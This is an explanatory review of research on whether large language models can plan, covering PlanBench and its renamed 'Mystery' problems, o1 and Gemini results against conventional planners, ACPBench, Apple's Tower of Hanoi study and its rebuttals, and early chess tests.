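*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the benchmark used in most of the early debate. Two of its eight kinds of task are planning proper (finding a valid plan and finding an optimal one). The others test related skills, such as checking a given plan, predicting the state after a series of actions, or replanning when a block has unexpectedly moved. The main set contains 600 Blocksworld problems, and a second domain, Logistics, involves moving packages by truck and plane. A program generates the problems, translates them into English and checks the answers.

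The benchmark's most useful feature was a set of renamed copies of its problems. A model could be relying on facts about blocks and hands from its training text instead of the stated rules, so the "Mystery" version changes the words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and stacking and unstacking become "overcome" and "feast". A block with nothing on top is a "province" and an empty hand is "harmony". A typical goal is that object C "craves" object B. Another version uses random strings of letters and digits. This renaming, called obfuscation, makes no difference to a conventional planner.

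InstructGPT-3, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, solved 6.8% of the 600 problems with one worked example, and GPT-4 solved 34.3%. GPT-4 correctly predicted the result of a given series of actions only 31.8% of the time, so it often lost track of the blocks even when it didn't have to choose the moves.

Models solved far fewer problems when the words in them were replaced with code words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported scores for ten models without reasoning training. The best, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems but only five of the 600 Mystery problems when given no example. GPT-4 solved one. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a full dictionary for translating the code words back into blocks, it solved only 10%. They took this as evidence that such models retrieve something close to a plan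 they have seen before and can't put one together from the rules.

### What o1 changed

The same paper tested o1-preview, the early version of o1, within a week of its release. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), added other domains.

| Problems | Number | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 97.8% |
| The same, with misleading words | 600 | 52.8% |
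| The same, with random strings | 600 | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | 23.6% |
| Logistics | 200 | 94% |
| Logistics, renamed | 200 | 52% |
| Sokoban | 55 | 12.7% |

o1's 52.8% on the misleading words was a real improvement, since no earlier model had reached even 5%. The random strings were newly generated, so o1 can't have memorized those names. But its scores differed across the first three rows of the table, where a planner that used only the stated rules would have scored the same. o1 did even worse on the longer problems, which kept their ordinary names but needed at least 20 actions, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28.

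Sokoban is a warehouse puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Llama 3.1 405B solved none of the puzzles it was given, though the grids were small and had at most four boxes.

Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal, for instance that D must be on C and C on D. o1-preview correctly identified 27 of them as impossible. For 19 it returned an empty plan with no explanation, and for the other 54 it produced a complete plan that could not work. Sometimes it also gave a justification for the bad plan, in one case that A was "on" C because A was on B and B was on C. With random strings it recognized only 16% of the impossible problems, and it classified 11.5% of the solvable ones as impossible. A search program can prove that a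 small problem has no solution by trying every state it can reach, so if o1-preview was doing anything like a search, it wasn't searching thoroughly.

o1-preview cost about 42 cents per problem, against less than a cent for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a free conventional planner, solved all 600 problems, plain and renamed, in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on the plain problems and 111 seconds on those renamed with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues noted that the version they used seemed to have a cap on its reasoning, which may have lowered its score and its cost.

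The follow-up study also tested a simple scaffold, in which a program checked each plan and sent any errors back to the model, which tried again. After seven rounds, o1-preview's score on the longer Blocksworld problems had risen from about 24% to 98.2%, and its total bill from $52 to $139. Its Sokoban score rose from 12.7% to 43.6%. The scaffold also guarantees that any plan it releases is valid. However, it works only where the rules are written precisely enough for a program to check plans against them, and in that case a conventional planner could often have solved the problem without the model.

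The gains were smaller on tasks more like those people give assistants. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 180 travel-planning problems, with all the necessary information about flights, hotels and restaurants in the prompt. It produced a correct itinerary for 10% of them, compared with the previous best of 4.4%.

### Competition problems

The largest comparison since then is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, all academic planning researchers, first published it in November 2025 and revised it in 2026 to include newer models. They avoided several weaknesses of earlier tests.

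The 360 test problems cover eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 problems in each. All were newly generated, so no model could have seen the answers. They are also far bigger than PlanBench's problems. The Blocksworld ones go up to 477 blocks, and some have plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a short list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools, so it could not write and run a planner. VAL, a standard validator, checked every plan.

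The three conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each problem. Of the three, researchers usually compare language models with LAMA. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition.

| Domain (45 problems each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
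| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots paint a pattern) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (coordinate planetary rovers) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
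| **Total out of 360** | **204** | **227** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **231** |

Scores rose sharply between generations of models. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without reasoning training, solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157, Gemini 2.5 Pro 161 and Gemini 3 Pro 233. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's reasoning training probably explains its improvement over GPT-4.1. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

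Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is much less solid. It is only 11 problems, or three percentage points, with one attempt at each problem. It also depends on the choice of domains, since Scorpion Maidu would be ahead by 211 to 201 without Childsnack. Someone could also use all three free planners. Taking the best planner in each domain gives 253 solved problems, and running all three on every problem would solve at least that many, at up to three times the computing time. It is fair to say that Gemini 3.1 Pro is about level with a good planner, which was not true of any language model two years earlier.

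The models win by large margins in Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions repeat many times. They do badly in Rovers, where several vehicles have to visit different places, take samples and pictures, and send back data. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about half as many Rovers problems as LAMA.

Miconic is the odd case because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nine problems, even though all three planners solved every problem and a simple method works. The lift can go to one passenger's floor, let her in, take her to her destination and let her out, then repeat this for the next passenger, using at most four actions for each. But with up to 470 passengers, the plan can run past 1,000 steps, and one wrong step makes it invalid. If a model made independent mistakes on one step in a thousand, it would finish a 1,000-step plan correctly only 37% of the time. To reach 90%, it would have to get about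 9,999 steps in 10,000 right. I suspect that occasional errors like these explain many of the failures on large problems, and that the successes there reflect high accuracy over long plans as much as skill at search. GPT-5's longest valid plan, also in Miconic, had 1,729 steps.

The choice of problems may also be mildly biased. They follow the competition's Learning Track, which Chen and colleagues also used because its test problems are much larger than its practice ones. Such problems favour a solver that can spot a domain's regularities and repeat them, while a general search program has to handle the full number of states.

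### What hidden names cost the models

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the 360 problems with a random string. The number of problems Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell from 245 to 231, still within three of Scorpion Maidu's total. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 233 to 203, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, while GPT-4.1 solved none.

The share of solved problems that a model loses when the names are changed has fallen from 41% for DeepSeek-R1 to 26% for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is the best evidence so far that the stronger models can work from the stated rules. But Gemini 3.1 Pro uses many more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536, so it still benefits from familiar names.

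In its visible reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognized four of the disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure alone, but it never recognized the other four. Recognizing a domain didn't appear to protect the model's score in the table, since it lost seven problems in each group of four.

A few scores rose after renaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 renamed Transport problems against 30 plain ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 renamed Blocksworld problems against 35. The simplest explanation is luck, since a gap of four or five problems in one domain means little when each model had only one attempt per problem. But some independent evidence suggests that meaningful names can hinder models. Chen and colleagues asked models to write planning programs and found that they sometimes did better when "dog" and "kitchen" became "o1" and "o3". They found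 this surprising and called for more experiments.

### The cost of a plan

The planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds on the problems they solved. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run, over 100 times the planners' memory limit. Corrêa and colleagues say the models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. The comparison therefore shows how many problems each kind of system can solve under its usual conditions, not how it would perform with the other's computing resources.

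Chen and colleagues gave a model a domain and two small problems and asked it for a Python program that would choose the next action in any problem from that domain. The model writes the program once, and an ordinary computer can then run it on any number of problems. If the program picks an impossible action, a wrapper substitutes a random possible one, so any plan that reaches the goal is valid. This system solved more competition problems than conventional planners did within the same time and memory. For a firm that plans deliveries every morning, reusing such a program makes much more sense than paying a reasoning model to plan each one from scratch.

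### A recipe that solves every Blocksworld problem

It works because many planning domains have a recipe, meaning a fixed procedure that solves every problem in them. Blocksworld's is very short:

1. Take the top block off any tower and put it on the table. Repeat until every block is on the table.
2. Build the goal towers from the bottom up.

This method always works because there is always a clear block to remove in the first stage, and each block is clear when it needs to be moved in the second. The first stage takes two actions for each block that started on top of another, and the second takes two for each block that must end up on another. With n blocks, at most n − 1 can be on top of another at the start or in the goal, so the whole plan takes at most 4(n − 1) actions.

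The recipe solves the three-block problem above without any search, producing the six-action plan in the table, although the same problem defeats a planner that works on one goal at a time. For five blocks the limit is 16 actions, which is also the most that any problem in PlanBench's main set requires. For 477 blocks the limit is 1,904.

To find a valid plan for 300 blocks, a model therefore has to work out the towers from a shuffled list of facts, follow a simple procedure and keep track of its place, but it doesn't have to search through an astronomical number of states. The task is still hard to do in text, and o1-preview usually failed at it with 20 blocks or fewer. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro often uses this simple procedure. In the example printed in the PlanBench paper, GPT-4 did the same on a small scale, dismantling both towers and then building the goal in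 six actions when four would have been enough. The paper counts the plan as a success because it is valid.

A program of a dozen lines that follows the recipe would solve all 45 Blocksworld problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 29 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34. The planners are general programs that receive no advice about blocks, so they have to search, and the largest problems are too big for that. When the model beats them here, it is probably because it knows or can discover a shortcut. Using a shortcut is a different skill from searching well, but it is valuable and arguably closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind with the Rubik's cube, where people made progress by studying the puzzle instead of trying every turn.

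Sokoban is a better test of search because it is the domain where shortcuts help least. The work needed to decide whether a Blocksworld problem has a solution grows only modestly with the problem's size. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and researchers don't expect to find a fast method that always works. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, and 14 when the names were hidden. The best planner solved 22. Models have made progress, since GPT-4.1 solved none, but they still trail the best planner.

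### Shortest plans, time and quantities

All these totals count any valid plan, even one with unnecessary moves. Putting every block on the table and then rebuilding is an easy way to get a valid plan, but often not a shortest one, because it moves blocks that could have stayed where they were. Finding a shortest plan in Blocksworld is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method for every case. Corrêa and colleagues say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans.

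Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, reach a more flattering conclusion about their employer's model. They work at Google DeepMind and tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems whose shortest plan they could calculate. In most of their problems the goal is one tower of chosen blocks, no two of which start in the same stack, and the bottom one never needs to move. The length of the shortest plan is then

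$$C = \sum_{b} 2\,d(b) + 2(k-1)$$

where k is the number of chosen blocks and d(b) is the number of blocks on top of block b at the start. In one of the smallest cases, the goal is to put one block on another. The first is under seven blocks and the second under three, so the shortest plan takes 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 22 actions.

They made three sets of such problems. In one the towers grew taller, in another there were more of them, and in the third everything grew at once. Gemini 3 Pro found a valid plan for 43 of the 124 problems, and 38 of those 43 plans were as short as possible. Some of the plans were hundreds of steps long. LAMA solved 14 problems, and a planner designed to guarantee shortest plans solved almost none. But both planners had only 60 seconds per problem, while Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes.

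The claim that the model plans "optimally" needs qualifying, because a simple rule also gives the shortest plan for these problems. The solver has to uncover each chosen block, leave everything else alone and stack the chosen blocks in order. No decision affects any other, which is why the formula is so simple. A fourth set put two chosen blocks in each tower, so a solver could save moves by taking them in the right order. Gemini 3 Pro solved 18 of those 50 problems, about the same proportion as before, but only five of its plans were the shortest possible. The others were typically 25% to 35% too long. The paper's text gives success rates of about 58% for this set and for one of the other three, but its detailed results show 18 of 50 and 14 of 43. The model was very good at finding the shortest plan when a simple rule produced it, but much less good when it had to weigh one saving against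 another.

Real plans also involve time and quantities. Temporal planning adds durations to the true-or-false facts used so far, which matter when two people can pack different rooms at once. Numeric planning adds numbers, such as how much the van can carry. Corrêa and colleagues list both, along with finding shortest plans, as open challenges for language models. *LexiCon* (2025) tests planning under temporal constraints stated in ordinary language. A high score in Blocksworld or Childsnack is weak evidence that a model can solve such problems, because a procedure that solves every case without resource limits or deadlines may fail once a deadline is added.

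## Whether a correct plan shows search or recall

A planner can arrive at a valid plan in at least three ways. It can look ahead, working out where the possible actions lead and comparing the results before choosing. It can follow a recipe it already knows, such as the one for Blocksworld, without comparing anything. Or it can repeat a solution it has seen to the same problem or a very similar one. A validator checks only the steps, so it accepts a valid plan produced in any of these ways.

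If a model recalls its plans instead of searching for them, its success doesn't support the premise that rewarding right answers teaches a model to search.

Memory alone can go a long way on small problems. Three blocks have 13 arrangements, which makes 169 combinations of start and goal, and a model could have memorized a plan for each. Ten blocks have about 3.5 quadrillion combinations, so no training text contains more than a tiny fraction of the answers. Four kinds of test can help to separate the methods:

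| Test | Remembered solution | Known recipe | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename everything | Fails, unless the model sees through the names | Works if the model recognizes the structure | Works as before |
| Make the problem much larger | Fails | Works until the model makes a slip | Gets harder as the possible states multiply |
| Remove every solution | Produces a plan anyway | Often produces a plan anyway | Finds the problem impossible, if the search is thorough |
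| Ask about the parts of planning | Little to go on | Knows the actions the recipe uses | Knows what is possible and where it leads |

These are idealized cases. A model can recall the first half of a plan and work out the rest, and a model that searches well but sometimes loses track of its progress will also fail on large problems. Renaming is the clearest test of whether a model relies on memorized wording, and the best models now do well on it. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its solved problems after renaming. But a model could still solve a renamed problem by applying a memorized method.

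### Testing the parts of planning

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues at IBM, 2025) points out that reaching a goal doesn't necessarily show that an agent can plan. The paper splits planning into seven smaller tasks and tests each with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions in 13 domains. On the multiple-choice questions, o1-preview averaged 87%, and GPT-4o averaged 78% with worked examples and a prompt to reason step by step.

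*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, removes the answer options because a conventional planner has to produce its own. It also adds an eighth task, naming a good next action, and has 130 questions per task. The examples below use the earlier three-block problem, where C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is A on B on C.

| Task | A correct answer for three blocks | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
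|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability: list every action possible now | Unstack C from A; pick up B | 25% | 44% |
| Progression: list everything an action changes | After unstacking C, the hand holds C and A is clear; C is no longer clear or on A, and the hand is no longer empty | 78% | 89% |
| Reachability: name a fact that can never become true | A is on A | 32% | 66% |
| Action reachability: name an action that can never become possible | Stack A on A | 1% | 12% |
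| Landmarks: name a fact that must become true on every route to the goal | The hand holds A | 29% | 56% |
| Validation: find the first impossible step in a faulty plan | Step 1, if the plan starts with "pick up A" | 62% | 26% |
| Justification: remove needless steps | Picking up B and putting it straight down again | 54% | 46% |
| Next action: name one that starts a shortest plan | Unstack C from A | 55% | 80% |

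Kokel and colleagues conclude that models have a very long way to go before they can plan reliably, but several of the low scores have simpler explanations. On the validation task, 86% of o1-preview's wrong answers were off by exactly one step, which looks more like a counting problem than a failure to understand the plan. The applicability task gives credit only for a complete list with nothing extra, and with partial credit o1-preview's score rises from 44% to 57%.

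The output limit is a bigger worry, because most models could write at most 1,000 tokens, which is very little for a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek V3, the same company's model without reasoning training, on six of the eight tasks. The limit may well have cut off R1's reasoning, so these scores are weak evidence of what it can do with a higher limit.

Some of the high scores are also weaker evidence of search than they seem. Nine of o1-preview's 16 correct answers on action reachability were "None", meaning that every action could eventually become possible. In another four, it answered that a block can't be stacked on or unstacked from itself, which it could do without considering any future states.

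Scoring 44% on the list of possible actions, against 80% on the next action, is strong evidence that a model doesn't work like Fast Downward, a conventional planner that generates all the possible actions and then compares them. It is only weak evidence that the model doesn't look ahead at all, because people can look ahead without listing every option. Somebody packing a kitchen, for example, doesn't start by listing every object she could pick up.

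### One planning ability or two?

Uneven scores across tasks could mean that some tasks are harder than others, or that the tasks draw on different abilities. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the 1,040 questions of ACPBench Hard to test which explanation holds. They tested openly available models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered the questions both directly and after written reasoning. In most cases, it also answered them with a scratchpad of files for keeping track of a search.

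Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, each test-taker has one ability θ, each question has one difficulty b, and the probability of a right answer is

$$p=\sigma(\theta-b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. If ability is 2 units higher, p is 88%. The version that did best in their comparison has two abilities and multiplies the two probabilities:

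$$p=\sigma(\theta_1-b_1)\times\sigma(\theta_2-b_2)$$

Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Suppose a model is 2 units above a question's difficulty on the first ability and 2 below on the second. Its chance of answering correctly is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%. Four more units of the first ability raise that only to 12%. If the abilities were added instead, the same improvement would raise the chance from 50% to 98%.

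Huang and colleagues chose how many abilities to assume using two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit and penalize extra parameters. Both favoured two abilities, but the BIC result is fragile. BIC's penalty depends on the sample size, and the published values match a sample of nine, the number of models in that analysis. Each model answered under three conditions, however, making 27 test-takers. With a sample of 27, BIC clearly favours one ability, scoring it about 22,656 against 23,801 for two (lower is better). AIC doesn't use the sample size and still favours two. Assuming two abilities also gives slightly better predictions of answers held back from the fitting, with 86.1% correct compared with 84.7% for one.

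The two abilities respond differently to model size and written reasoning. Huang and colleagues call the first operational reasoning, which means knowing what an action requires and what it changes. Applicability, progression, validation and next action depend mostly on it. Reachability, action reachability and landmarks depend mostly on the second, structural enumeration, which means judging what can or must happen across all possible futures. Larger models were much better at operational reasoning, with a coefficient of +4.34 on the logarithm of model size, compared with +0.07 for structural enumeration. Written reasoning raised operational reasoning by 1.81 units and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39.

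In one experiment, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 57% on reachability questions with ordinary written reasoning and 70% when researchers gave it a complete list of the facts that could come true. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored 35%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. A false list lowered the score to about 36%, so the list's content mattered, not just the longer prompt. But the complete list barely changed the score on action reachability (7% to 10%) and didn't help on landmarks (54% to 52%), so the lack of a list can't fully explain the model's errors.

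This result may not extend to frontier models, which Huang and colleagues didn't test. They say that structural reasoning might appear at larger scales or under different training. Scores on action reachability were also so close to zero that small improvements would be hard to see. In earlier results from Kokel and colleagues, o1-preview scored about twice as high as GPT-4o on reachability and landmarks, two of the three tasks where reasoning should hardly help. Those two models differ in more than reasoning training, but the gap is hard to reconcile with a general ceiling on the second ability.

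### Apple's growing puzzles

The best-known claim that reasoning models can't really plan came from Apple researchers in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). They tested models on four puzzles that can be made steadily larger. One was a form of Blocksworld. In another, checker jumping, red and blue pieces on a line have to swap sides. In a third, river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.

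The fourth, the Tower of Hanoi, has three pegs and a stack of disks. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Like Blocksworld, it has a recipe. To move eight disks, the player moves the top seven to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, then moves the seven on top of it. The same steps work for the seven, and so on down to one. Each added disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks take 31, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

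Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared models with and without reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, collecting 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both fell to about zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, then began to write less near the size where their accuracy collapsed, despite having plenty of tokens left. Giving them an algorithm for solving Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving skills for planning.

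*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the quickest well-known reply. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper's three main objections are not equally sound.

The first criticism is right. Apple had asked models to solve river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which is impossible, and had scored them as failing. Apple's revised version drops those cases but keeps the conclusion, because most models had already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 crossings.

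The second objection is that models run out of tokens, or stop early to avoid running out. At about ten tokens per move, 15 disks need roughly 328,000 tokens, far beyond the 64,000 allowed. Apple removed the puzzles above 12 disks for this reason. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and the models were already failing there. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short, citing an output in which one wrote that it would stop for this reason. This is unlikely to be the general explanation, because in Apple's data the first mistake with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255, and making a wrong move does not shorten the answer.

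Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The test was small, as Lawsen acknowledges. It is also weak evidence that models search, because many programming textbooks include such programs and a model could easily have memorized the method.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times per setting. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the current position. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and struggled from four disks onwards. Their moves were mostly legal, but they went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

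The results for river crossing were very different. When tested only on solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, and it had little trouble with the three-pair case that the models Apple tested had failed. The 100-pair case needs no search, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings. Every actor is always with their own agent, so no rule is broken. This method doesn't work with a boat that holds three, and there the model succeeded least often with four or five pairs.

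The model also used the most tokens on those harder cases, far more than on the 100-pair one. This is some of the better evidence that a reasoning model does something like search when it has no known procedure to follow, because its token use rose with the difficulty of finding a solution rather than with the solution's length. However, the evidence comes from one model and ten trials per setting.

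Models make mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi even though the procedure for solving it is simple. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models ten disks with shuffled labels, so that they couldn't copy a memorized list of moves, and asked for the first part of the solution. Accuracy fell sharply as the required number of moves grew. The decline fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate, which the paper takes as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

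Apple's figures don't quite fit the simplest version of that explanation, in which the model has a fixed chance of error on each move. If the first mistake in an eight-disk puzzle comes around move 40, the error rate is roughly 2% per move. A model with that error rate would complete the 31 moves for five disks only about half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. So the error rate seems to rise with the size of the puzzle. The cause could still be difficulty keeping track, since there are more disks to follow. That would fit Apple's finding that supplying the algorithm didn't help, because a model that already knows the algorithm gains nothing from being given it.

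The Hanoi results are therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models carried out long procedures unreliably, but poor evidence about search, because the puzzle doesn't require any. GPT-5 later produced much longer valid plans, so the results are also out of date as a measure of how long a plan models can produce.

### Does the written reasoning show how the model found the plan?

One way to tell whether a model searched for a plan or recalled it is to read its reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues extracted the candidate solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning and checked each one. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right answer early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tried wrong answers first and reached the right one late, which looks very much like search. On the hardest puzzles, it never found the right answer and often stuck with an early mistake.

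The steps a model writes out may not be how it finds its answer. Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper, *Beyond Semantics*. They trained models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, and then giving the route. Since A* has exact rules, a program could check the steps as well as the route. Models trained on these steps did much better than models trained on answers alone. But the models trained on steps often gave a correct route after writing steps that broke the rules of A*.

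The researchers then paired each maze with steps from an unrelated one. Models trained on these mismatched steps did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and sometimes better, including on mazes unlike the ones in training. One possible reason is that writing more tokens gives a model more computation before it answers, regardless of their content.

This result is strong, but it covers only models that learned to imitate text the researchers had chosen. A reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning keeps whatever kinds of text tend to come before right answers, which could favour text that helps produce them. The experiment still shows that a model is not necessarily carrying out a search just because its text reads like one.

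A model's text can also understate what the model computes internally. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time, while the model's own judgments of the same answers were right 50% of the time. On questions about what an action changes, the probe reached 88%. The model evidently contained some relevant information that its answers didn't reflect. A model might also look ahead without writing out its reasoning, as a network can when it picks a chess move.

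### "It only recalls, so it does not plan"

People who deny that language models plan usually rely on some version of this argument. It has four steps, and each raises a different disagreement.

The models were trained on an enormous amount of text, including planning problems and their solutions, so a correct plan may be recalled. This is a reasonable explanation for Blocksworld with five blocks or the standard Tower of Hanoi. But the models can't have recalled whole plans in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, because the large problems were all new. The argument for recall would then have to be that models recall *methods*, which is a very plausible but much weaker claim.

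Another observation is that models fail when a problem changes in ways that wouldn't trouble a real planner. This described GPT-4 well on the renamed Blocksworld problems, but it describes newer models less well each year. Familiar material can still mislead them. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how familiar puzzles fool models, o3 solved 89 of 149 puzzles and GPT-4o solved 44. GPT-4o solved only three puzzles that o3 didn't. The results were much less one-sided for Anthropic's pair. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning solved 37 puzzles that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet without reasoning didn't, while the older model solved 25 that Sonnet 4 didn't. The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning, so the gains can't all be attributed to reasoning.

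The argument's third step, that the model has no general method, doesn't follow from such failures. People also get slower and make more mistakes when familiar words are replaced with nonsense, and a person who loses count at the fortieth move of a Hanoi puzzle may understand it perfectly. The inference would have support if models failed more often on problems that rarely appear in training text, even short ones. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that rarity in the training data may explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in Hanoi but only about four in river crossing. They had no access to that data, so this is a guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro later solved the same three-pair river-crossing puzzle, so the weakness wasn't common to all reasoning models.

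The argument's final claim, that remembering a method and applying it isn't planning, is largely a dispute about words. Two people watching a model use the recipe to dismantle and rebuild 300 blocks could disagree about whether it is planning or following instructions, yet both expect it to manage 301. By the definition of consequentialist planning given earlier, a model plans if it picks actions because of their predicted effects. Someone who picks a recipe because it will produce the right towers has made one such choice, and may make no others until the job is done. Most people plan a house move in a similar way, following a checklist from the removal firm and working out a few details themselves.

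The remaining disagreements are about what models will do next, and experiments can settle them. If models mainly apply remembered methods, they should do badly in newly invented domains with no published solution method, even when the problems are short enough to avoid slips, and more reasoning effort should help very little. If they can search, they should solve more of these problems as their effort increases, use more tokens where there are more dead ends, and recognize impossible problems more often. Sokoban is the closest existing test, since it has no general shortcut. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well there when the names were hidden, which is hard to explain by memory alone, but it still trailed the best conventional planner.

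## Choosing moves in strategic games

Games against an opponent differ from puzzles such as Sokoban because the result of a move depends on the opponent's reply, and the opponent usually wants the move to fail. By 2025, reasoning models played chess far better than most other language models. But most tests of chess skill also measure whether a model can submit a legal move in the right format.

### What an opponent adds to a plan

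Suppose it is X's turn in this game of noughts and crosses, where the numbers mark the empty squares:

```
 X | 2 | O
---+---+---
 4 | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | X
```

If O never moved again, X could complete the left column by taking 4 and 7 in either order, and a classical planner would rate both orders as equal. But if X takes 4 first, O takes 7 and wins on the diagonal. If X takes 7 first, X blocks the diagonal and threatens to win at both 4 and 8, and O can block only one.

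X therefore has a winning plan, but no fixed pair of moves is sure to work. X has to take 7 and then take 4, unless O has just taken 4, in which case X takes 8. A program can find such plans by working backwards from finished games:

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\text{the result} & \text{if the game is over}\\ \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if it is the planner's turn}\\ \min_a V(s_a) & \text{if it is the opponent's turn}\end{cases}$$

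Here V(s) is the value of position s to the planner, and s_a is the position after move a. The planner picks the move that leads to the highest-value position and assumes the opponent will pick the one that leads to the lowest.

Plans of this kind grow very quickly. If the opponent has 30 possible replies each time, a plan for five of one's own moves must include a fifth move for each of 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences of replies. Chess programs therefore search a limited distance ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach.

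### Chess against random moves

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) first tested language models against a very weak opponent, a program that picks legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games as Black. On its turn, it could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or submit a move. It received no record of earlier moves, so it had to form any plan afresh from the board. A model forfeited the game if it made three invalid attempts in a row or went ten exchanges without moving. The game was a draw after 100 moves by each side.

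| Average result | Won | Drew | Lost by checkmate | Forfeited for instruction-following errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 reasoning models | 45.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| 29 other models | 0.7% | 24.6% | 2.8% | 71.9% |

The averages leave out more than ten other models that scored zero, often because of the same kind of error.

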